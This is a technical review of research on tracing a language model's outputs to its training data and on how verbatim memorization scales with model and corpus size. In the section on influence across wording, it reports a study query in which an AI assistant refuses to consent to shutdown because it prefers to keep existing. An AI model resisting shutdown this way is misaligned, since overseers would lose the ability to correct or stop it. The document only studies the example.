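| | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as a linear function of a small change. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each text without retraining. In their tests, the estimate's correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so it could show which scores to distrust.

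These correlations are much higher than the LDS values above, but exactly repeating the run makes the test easier by removing nearly all the training noise. The runs also started from already-trained models.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models trained from scratch. MAGIC calculates the exact effect of a small change in a text's weight. The models learned from web text and artificial arithmetic, which included multiplication followed by addition but never addition followed by multiplication. The test was 200 problems with addition first. For a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation failed over the full training run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backwards through training, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed.

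Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores had an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets and has a sampling error of about 0.3, so the results are consistent with either no agreement or moderate agreement.

The same method predicted retraining very accurately over short stretches. Lee and colleagues resumed training a 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, and retrained each stretch on 48 subsets. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for all four stretches and at least 0.99 for three. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, though the longer stretches also used smaller batches. So an exact first-order calculation can predict retraining well when little training follows the removal, but there is no evidence yet that it can do so over a whole pretraining run.

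### Finding the text that taught something

Researchers can also test attribution on knowledge whose source they control. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a particular property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Apart from training noise, the removed sentences must explain this difference. They then checked whether influence scores for the full model identified those sentences.

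The models used GPT-2 architectures and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. Filtering clearly affected some of these properties. In the largest model, it lowered accuracy on negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that need a negation) from 86 to 54 percent.

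For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and some that mentioned only one. This lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, which left 52 usable facts for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 261 for one trained on Wikipedia.

The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods. Each search covered about five million sampled sentences.

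| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| Negative polarity items | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and licensed text | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar did best on facts, and comparing gradients without a curvature correction did worst throughout. Even 26 percent is far above chance when only a few of the five million sentences support a fact. BM25's perfect result on reflexive pronouns is less impressive because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, which a keyword search can look for directly.

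A high-scoring sentence without the property is also not necessarily a mistake. In the grammatical tests, most of these sentences were still related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these partial matches may have raised the probability of the right name, but others seem to be artefacts. About 22 percent of the top ten were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which rank highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

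Chang and colleagues ran a larger search with their 8-billion-parameter model and factual prompts. They measured how often the top ten results included a text that states the fact. They also trained the model for one extra step on each result and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | States the fact, 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | Gain from one step (points) | States the fact, all of C4 | Gain from one step (points) |
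|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79% | 0.31 | 83% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 | 52% | 2.11 |

TrackStar was clearly worse at finding statements of the fact, but training on the texts it retrieved had a larger effect. Even training on the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset links to each fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, less than training on TrackStar's results. The dataset's links were made automatically, though, and some are wrong. Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts that state a fact often aren't the ones that most affect the model's prediction.

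The one-step test favours TrackStar, however, because gradient methods like it estimate the effect of a small update to the finished model, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The test doesn't show what would have happened if the text had been missing from the start. Chang and colleagues used it because they considered retraining intractable at this scale.

TrackStar ranked factual statements higher as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more tokens. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its results stayed the same. BM25's lead in finding these statements therefore narrowed, though it was still wide at 8 billion parameters. This may mean that larger models rely more on texts that state a fact outright.

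Results from small searches can also be misleading. When TRAK searched for the right sentence among about 300 candidates per fact, its *mean reciprocal rank* (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result) was 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

Dagli and colleagues tested attribution on leaked test questions. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model on web text that included 100 copies each of certain mathematics problems. The fine-tuned models solved 82 to 90 percent of the leaked problems but only about 10 to 12 percent of others. For 62 percent of the leaked problems, the attribution method LoGra gave the training copy one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

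Counting the lowest scores makes this result look better than it is. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGra ranked the copies of 15 near the top and the copies of 12 near the bottom, with large negative scores. Taken literally, a negative score means that training on the problem made the model worse at it. For these 12, LoGra detected a connection but got its direction wrong.

### Removing the highest-ranked text

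In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model less toxic by removing the training text that contributed most to toxic output. They trained Pythia-160M on one billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to estimate each document's average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, by 21 percent. Halving the training data presumably caused some of that increase.

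Coalson and colleagues found that many high-scoring documents were full of harmless common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". A single score for a long document can also hide a short toxic passage. They therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on non-toxic completions. They selected 2 percent of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of toxic ones, from the documents where high scores were densest. They then trained the model to give these tokens low probability instead of deleting them.

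The table compares this with two simpler filters. Toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the highest score (from 0 to 1) that a classifier gave to any of a prompt's 25 completions.

| Training of Pythia-160M | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 25.8 |
| Without documents containing banned words | 0.413 | 25.6 |
| Without documents a classifier marked as toxic | 0.339 | 25.6 |
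| With a penalty on tokens chosen by influence | 0.101 | 26.8 |

The token method did far better than document removal, but it both selects text more finely and penalizes that text instead of removing it. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Comparing document removal with the banned-word list, which reduced toxicity by 26 percent, is a better test of document-level influence scores. This comparison is also inexact, because the researchers replaced the filtered documents with clean text.

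Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has compared the token method with a low-compute token classifier using the same total compute. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on an H100. Scoring them with Pythia-160M and further speed-ups takes 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected this way worked nearly as well for the larger models. Matlin and colleagues suggest running such comparisons on open testbeds, including DATE-LM, which Jiao and colleagues released in 2025.

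Removing influential sentences has worked better in narrower settings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai and colleagues, 2026), as described by Sindlinger and colleagues, covered 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

Lee and colleagues removed whole types of arithmetic text from the training data. Without worked examples, their model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. Removing simple arithmetic facts reduced the number solved to 126, while removing code or verbal explanations made little difference. Influence scores over a short stretch of training had ranked the four types in the same order. However, a random ranking of four types would match by chance 1 time in 24, and worked examples were easy to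 guess as the most influential type because they had the same format as the test.

### Noise, groups and generic matches

Even influence scores that are accurate for one training run may be poor predictors of the scores for another. When Lee and colleagues repeated their calculation on the same blocks of text with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings of individual blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs. Counterfactual influence is an average over runs, so a single run's scores are a poor estimate of it in this setting. If the true correlation between runs were 0.09, a researcher would have to average the scores from about 43 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the long-run average. Those extra runs would use up much of the compute saved by avoiding retraining.

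Patterns by type of text did recur from run to run. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were consistently more than twice as common in the highest- and lowest-scoring text as in the corpus. Influence estimates may therefore be more useful for learning which kinds of text matter than for identifying particular documents.

Summing individual scores also ignores interactions between texts. Min and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a penalty from the sum. In simplified form, their prediction of a subset's usefulness is

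$$\hat{U}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i - \lambda \Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} u_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the score of text $i$ and $u_i$ is the direction in which training on it moves the model. As an invented example, let every text have a score of 1 and a direction of length 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. One text is then worth 0.8. Two texts with unrelated directions are worth 1.6, but two copies of the same text are worth only 1.2.

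With this penalty, the average rank correlation rose to 0.36, about twice that of TracIn. The result held when 30 of the subsets were retrained with three different seeds. But GRASP also computes the individual scores differently, and its weights were tuned on separate development tasks, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

Another objection is that influence scores often reflect the general form of a query. For a question about a chemical element, the highest-scoring training texts might be other short questions, or texts that repeat the same common words. Both Sindlinger and colleagues and Coalson and colleagues found that subtracting the influence on a contrasting query helps, but this requires a suitable contrast.

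*Concept Influence* (2026), by Kowal and colleagues, proposes a different remedy. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. The method measures how strongly a query activates this direction and uses the gradient of that activation, $\nabla f_v$, in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

$$\nabla f_v^{\top} H^{-1} g_m.$$

Sindlinger and colleagues report that this recovers text related to the target trait more directly than the standard formula does. However, the researcher has to choose the trait in advance, and the score estimates a training text's effect on the trait's activation, not its counterfactual influence on the query's loss. To compare the score with IN and OUT models, researchers would therefore have to measure the same activation in each model.

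### Testing larger models

No published study appears to compare influence estimates with retraining for a frontier model. The largest model in STRIDE's table took about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train, and a typical frontier model of 2026 takes more than 600,000 times as much. Retraining that frontier model on 256 subsets, each containing 30 percent of its training data, would take as much compute as 77 full runs and cost about $17 billion at the prices used earlier.

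A developer could test short stretches of training for much less. It could resume from a checkpoint for 0.1 percent of the run and repeat this on 48 subsets, as Lee and colleagues did. That would use about 5 percent of the compute for a full run and cost roughly $11 million. The test would show whether the scores predict the immediate effect of removing text from a frontier model's training data, but not how much of that effect remains at the end of training.

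## Does verbatim memorization grow with the model and the corpus?

Testing whether a model can reproduce a text requires no retraining, so researchers have measured verbatim memorization in much larger models than they can retrain. They usually split a training text into a *prefix* and a *suffix*, give the model the prefix, and have it generate the most probable token at every step. The text counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

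### The probability of extraction

Chatbots normally choose each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability $p$ that one such output reproduces the suffix. For a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens,

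$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model computes all these probabilities in one pass over the true text, so nobody has to generate thousands of outputs and count the matches. The product shrinks quickly with length. If every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, $p$ is only 0.5 percent. Over $n$ independent outputs, the chance that at least one reproduces the suffix is

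$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In one of the paper's examples, Pythia 12B generated the most probable token at every step and got the first 36 tokens of a training passage right. At the next position, the correct token was only the second most probable, and the output no longer matched the passage. Under the standard test, this passage would count as unextracted. But with random sampling, the probability $p$ of producing it in one attempt was 16.2 percent. Six attempts would give a $1 - 0.838^6$, or 65 percent, chance of producing it at least once, and 13 attempts would give about 90 percent.

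The table shows results for 10,000 emails from the training data, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens each. For the last column, the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. This limits what repeated sampling can extract, because the model can never produce a suffix if one of its tokens is outside the top 40 at that step.

| Pythia model | Extracted by the standard test | Extractable with unlimited sampling |
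|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.76% | – |
| 2.8 billion | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| 12 billion | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Both measures rise with model size, and the standard test misses most of what the models could eventually produce. But unlimited sampling overstates the practical risk, because some emails would take an enormous number of attempts and a model can produce a text by luck. To check for luck, Hayes and colleagues tested the 2.8-billion-parameter model on unseen emails from another collection. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4 percent of the training emails had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 percent of the unseen ones.

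The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B on the standard test, but GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of samples tested.

### Growth within model families

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that verbatim memorization grows log-linearly with model size, so each doubling of the parameters adds about the same amount. It grows in the same way with the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the prompt. They expected memorization to get worse as models grew, at least without countermeasures, but found a more complicated pattern across model families.

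The models that Liu and colleagues trained for their deletion experiment are a cleaner test of size, because all four started from the same 33.6 billion tokens. The smallest, with about 350 million parameters, could complete 76,648 document openings word for word. The count rose to 116,270 at 774 million parameters, 151,598 at 1.6 billion and 175,813 at 2.8 billion. It therefore grew by roughly 30,000 to 35,000 with each doubling in size, which is close to log-linear.

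*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compares 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code. The test was whether a model, given 32 tokens of training text, reproduced the next 32. Larger models memorized a larger share of the text than smaller ones in the same family. The share also differed by a factor of up to 100 among families, with StarCoder highest at nearly 10 percent and the first OLMo models lowest.

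Newer models did not consistently memorize more or less. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced 39,219 of its test sequences, compared with 5,785 for the first OLMo model of that size. But OLMo 3 reproduced a smaller share than OLMo 2 at both sizes they share. Chen and colleagues attribute the decrease to OLMo 3's larger corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. That explanation is an inference, because the two generations also differ in text mix and other training choices.

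Comparisons between model families also depend on the test sequences. The test set contains 300,000 sequences from each domain of a model's corpus, regardless of the domain's size, and the domains differ between families. For OLMo 2, nearly a third of the one-billion-parameter model's memorized sequences came from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions. In the code domain that both corpora label "starcoder", the newer model reproduced 8,188 sequences and the older one 2,834, a factor of 2.9, whereas the totals across all domains differ by a factor of 6.8.

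The kind of text that models memorize changes with size too. Ordinary prose made up 5.5 percent of the memorized sequences for Pythia 1B and 8.6 percent for Pythia 12B. For OpenLLaMA, its share rose from 21.9 percent at 3 billion parameters to 28.1 percent at 13 billion. The categories are rough. For Pythia, the researchers grouped emails with code as structured text and counted a set of mathematics problems as prose.

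### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated online without permission. They chose 100 at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

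They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability $p$ of the next 50, the suffix. They counted the suffix as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall within an extracted suffix.

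For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3 percent. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for this book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, $p \ge 1\%$ | *Harry Potter*, $p \ge 50\%$ | *Sandman Slim*, $p \ge 1\%$ | *Sandman Slim*, $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
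| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, but most of the 200 books had less than 2 percent coverage even in Llama 3.1 70B, and that model recited only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. Being in the corpus therefore wasn't enough for a book to be memorized. A larger model also doesn't memorize more of every book. At the strictest threshold, Pythia 12B recited more of *Sandman Slim* than a Llama model almost six times its size.

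Models of similar size from different developers also gave very different results. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Qwen's and DeepSeek's developers haven't said whether they used Books3, so their models may have been trained on only parts of the book.

Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones, the opposite of the change from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, far more than it used for Llama 1, so a larger corpus doesn't always reduce memorization of a particular book. The larger corpus may contain more copies and quotations of that book, but Meta hasn't published the data needed to count them.

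These figures are probably too low, because a longer prefix can extract more of a book. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. But every window starts with actual text from the book, so high coverage doesn't mean the model could recite the book from beginning to end.

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the book's first line, and the next chapter heading whenever it reached the end of a chapter. The model otherwise continued from its own output, 50 tokens at a time, using beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and ends with the most probable one it has found. The researchers describe this as an extreme case. They tested models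 that had not yet been trained as chatbots, so the results don't show how easily a commercial chatbot would produce the same passages.

### Capacity

Larger models may recite more simply because they can store more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement over guessing must come from storing the text itself. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and therefore contained $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits of information. If the trained model gives a sequence the probability $q$, then

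$$\text{bits stored} = 704 + \log_2 q.$$

A sequence the model predicts perfectly has $q = 1$ and counts as 704 stored bits, and one it predicts no better than chance counts as zero. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

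Other experiments give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the amount per parameter depends on the set-up.

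If 3.6 bits per parameter held for Llama 3.1 70B, its capacity would be about 250 billion bits, or 0.017 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. That would be too little to store more than a small part of the corpus word for word. However, *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters at an assumed one bit each, would take up only about a millionth of that capacity. Capacity limits the total amount a model can memorize, but it doesn't explain why Llama memorized *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*.

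Extrapolating to a frontier model is also risky because the random-token models had at most about 20 million parameters and trained on the same data many times. They trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, which is about 500 passes over a dataset of 4 million sequences. Even then, the models trained on the most data had not reached their capacity. A frontier model trains on most text far fewer times and may never come close to filling its capacity with particular passages.

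### Retention of rare text

A larger model may also forget less between encounters with a rare text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. A feature's value is how often its task occurs times how much the feature reduces the loss on that task, and training keeps the most valuable features.

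Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data, and its features reduce the loss on that task by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5 percent and has one feature, which reduces the loss on that task by 1. Averaged over all the data, the first four common features reduce the loss by 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare one reduces it by 0.05. A model with room for only four features therefore learns the four common ones. It needs room for a fifth to keep the rare one, even with unlimited training data.

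Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the training data at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens in a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions, and they could also solve examples not in the training data. When the researchers inserted the same number of examples in widely spaced groups, the models learned the comparison task less well, as we would expect if they forget between groups.

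Gradients suggest that this forgetting happens because updates from ordinary text disturb what the model learned about the inserted task, and that they disturb less of it in the larger model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between these updates and the direction that mattered for the task averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero and the standard deviation was only 0.02.

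The experiment shows that larger models retain rare tasks better, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Applying this result to verbatim memorization is an inference, because a task has a general rule that many different examples reinforce, whereas a rare document may occur only once.

### Copies, deduplication and tokens per parameter

The effect of copies on memorization has the strongest experimental support, because *Hubble* assigned the number of copies at random. Comparisons of texts already in a corpus are harder to interpret. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorted Pythia sequences into memorized and unmemorized groups before examining repetition. In the unmemorized group, recall was lower for sequences with more than about 18 repetitions. This doesn't mean that copies reduce memorization, because sequences that remain unmemorized after dozens of repetitions are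 probably unusually hard to learn, and sorting by outcome groups them together.

Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore reduce verbatim memorization, but comparisons between released models don't show by how much, because developers change their deduplication along with the rest of the corpus, the model design and the training procedure.

Using carefully deduplicated web text, Morris and colleagues found that memorization per sequence rose with the number of parameters and fell with the size of the dataset. They also used the ratio of model capacity to dataset size to predict how well a simple loss-based attack would identify training text, and tested the predictions on two larger models. To combine corpus and model size in one measure, the table converts their dataset sizes into training tokens per parameter, assuming 64 tokens per sequence. The attack's score is F1,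 which accounts for both false alarms and misses, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Models that differed in size by a factor of 12 gave similar results at the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. This is good evidence that the ratio matters for typical text, although the test measures whether an attack can detect that a text was in the training data, which is easier than getting the model to recite it. Current models generally train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and the formula predicts that at such ratios the attack will do no better than guessing on an average text. The formula gives little information about a book with many copies in the corpus.

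Trends within a model family can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratio of training tokens to parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a model with twice the parameters has half the tokens per parameter. Hubble varied model size and corpus size separately and found that each affects memorization, but it used only one training run per setting. Its results on timing also complicate the comparison, because two models with the same ratio can memorize a text differently if the text appears later in one model's training.

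The total amount of memorized text can grow even when the memorized share of the corpus falls. If a developer doubles the corpus and the memorized share drops from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, the number of memorized sequences rises by 40 percent.

### Reciting text that was not in the corpus

A model that recites a text may have learned the wording from another version of it. In the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, the retrained models could still complete up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences, and this share changed little between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

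*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment as part of its shared training run. The model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although its training data did not contain them in that form. The two experiments used different models and training text, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 40 percent.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent to be in the training data of Google's Gemma 2 models, such as part of a news article and a company blog post. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each text. In one method, they replaced half the tokens with random ones, differently in each version. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then recited the original text exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally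 worked, because it changes the tokens but not the words. Splitting the text into 25-token fragments surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

Larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, were generally better at assembling a text from the same altered versions, and the researchers suggest that frontier models would be better still. The altered versions contained the information in the original, but a search for long exact matches would not have found it.

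Some text is also predictable enough for a model to complete without having memorized it. As Morris and colleagues enlarged their deduplicated dataset, the share of training sequences that a model could complete fell, then levelled off at almost exactly the share of unseen sequences that the same model could complete. Once the dataset was large enough, the models' general ability to predict text could therefore fully explain their success on training text.

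Chance and general ability are much less plausible explanations for long, distinctive passages. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. For one novel, no 50-token suffix had a probability above $10^{-13}$ percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. But a model may have learned even a distinctive passage from somewhere other than the document being tested. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could recite four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model could have learned from many other sources.

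## Do larger models carry influence between texts with different wording?

Zhang and colleagues trained 112-million-parameter models and found that strong influence usually occurred between texts that shared long stretches of wording. They conjectured that more capable models would also show strong influence between texts that share only their meaning, such as two independent reports of an earthquake.

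### What would count as a test

Larger models memorize more, so a document's influence on every related text may grow with model size even if the model has learned only wording. To compare sizes fairly, we can ask what share of a document's influence on itself carries over to the other text:

$$T(x \Rightarrow x') = \frac{\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x')}{\mathrm{mem}(x)}.$$

The table calculates this share for four of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues printed.

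| Training text and validation text | Memorization | Influence | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same story about archaeologists | 0.378 | 0.378 | 1.00 |
| Nearly identical reports on Pope Benedict's book | 0.165 | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| Two edited versions of an ice hockey report | 0.144 | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| Two notices of a turkey recall with some common phrasing | 0.209 | 0.036 | 0.17 |

The share falls as the texts have less wording in common, though four pairs can only illustrate this pattern. If the conjecture is right, the share should fall more slowly in larger models.

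Zhang and colleagues suggested testing this with two versions of the same Wikipedia article, separated by many years or edits. One version would go into the training data and the other would serve as the test text. But editors change facts as well as wording, and the OUT models may have learned the same facts from other web pages. The two versions will also share names and dates, so the test needs a control text with the same names but different facts.

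Testing a model on invented facts avoids the problem that it may have learned them from other sources. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that added fictional knowledge, some of it paraphrased, to a model's training data. Separate questions tested whether the model had memorized the text, could recall the same meaning in different wording, and could draw conclusions that require combining several facts.

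### From shared words to shared themes

Most evidence from larger models consists of influence estimates. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but were about survival or parting. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which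 a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in the desert.

Other queries showed the same change. The score in the table estimates how much adding one copy of the sequence to the training data would increase the log-probability of the whole answer.

| Query | Example for 810 million parameters | Score | Example for 52 billion parameters | Score |
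|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why an AI shouldn't trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that also uses the phrase "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | An article on designing safe objectives for AI agents | 0.126 |
| A comic, false account of Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band named in the answer | 2.570 | A satire on Brexit | 0.096 |
| A sum about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator | 0.411 | A worked calculation about numbers of friends | 0.081 |
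| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search written in Java | 0.015 |
| How economists measure inflation | A passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | A passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

The inflation query is an exception to the change in theme. For simple facts, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer. Famous quotations are another exception, because their top sequences contained the quotation itself at every model size. Larger models therefore still depend on exact wording when the training data contain it.

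This comparison relies mainly on the researchers' reading of individual sequences. The queries may also have been unusually hard for the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, because a model larger than any of the four wrote the assistant's answers. If the smallest model doesn't capture an answer's meaning, it may connect the answer to other text only through individual words.

Translation is a cleaner test. For the shutdown query and another about water, Grosse and colleagues took each model's ten most influential English sequences and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew gradually with model size. English and Korean have almost no tokens in common, so shared wording is very unlikely to explain this result.

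However, each model was tested on its own top ten sequences. The smallest model's sequences ranked highly because they shared English words with the query, and translation removes those words. Testing all four models on the same sequences would show whether a larger model carries more influence from a given text into another language.

### Weaker influence from each text

In every row of the table, the example for the larger model has the lower score, which complicates the conjecture's prediction of *strong* influence between differently worded texts. Adding the comment on parody would nearly double the probability of the smaller model's answer about trading harmlessness for helpfulness, while adding the article on AI agents would raise the probability of the larger model's answer by only 13 percent. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the printed sequence is not always the top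 one and the larger model may have found the answers easier to predict. Still, they show no sign that single documents with a related theme have a large effect.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence has a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning very high scores are rare but account for much of the total. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query, though 1 percent of the sequences they searched is still a very large number of texts. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many training examples together.

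If that is right, retraining without a single document would rarely reveal influence based on meaning, and researchers would need to remove related documents together or average over many pairs of texts.

### Reversing the order

Training sentences with the same meaning as a query did not always have high influence. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences for the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", in which the model has to predict the name. Sentences that reworded this fact had consistently high influence if the description of the office came before the name.

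Influence fell sharply when the name came before the description, although the sentence stated the same fact. Deleting the description from these reversed sentences made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its connection with the office. The order of languages had a similar effect in translation. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, one training text with English before Mandarin had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This pattern held across model sizes.

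Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause is where a model stores information. The lower layers process words the model has already read, and the upper layers predict the next word. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers process the name, but answering the query requires the upper layers to produce it. They caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so the model might still learn to connect the two orders over a full training run.

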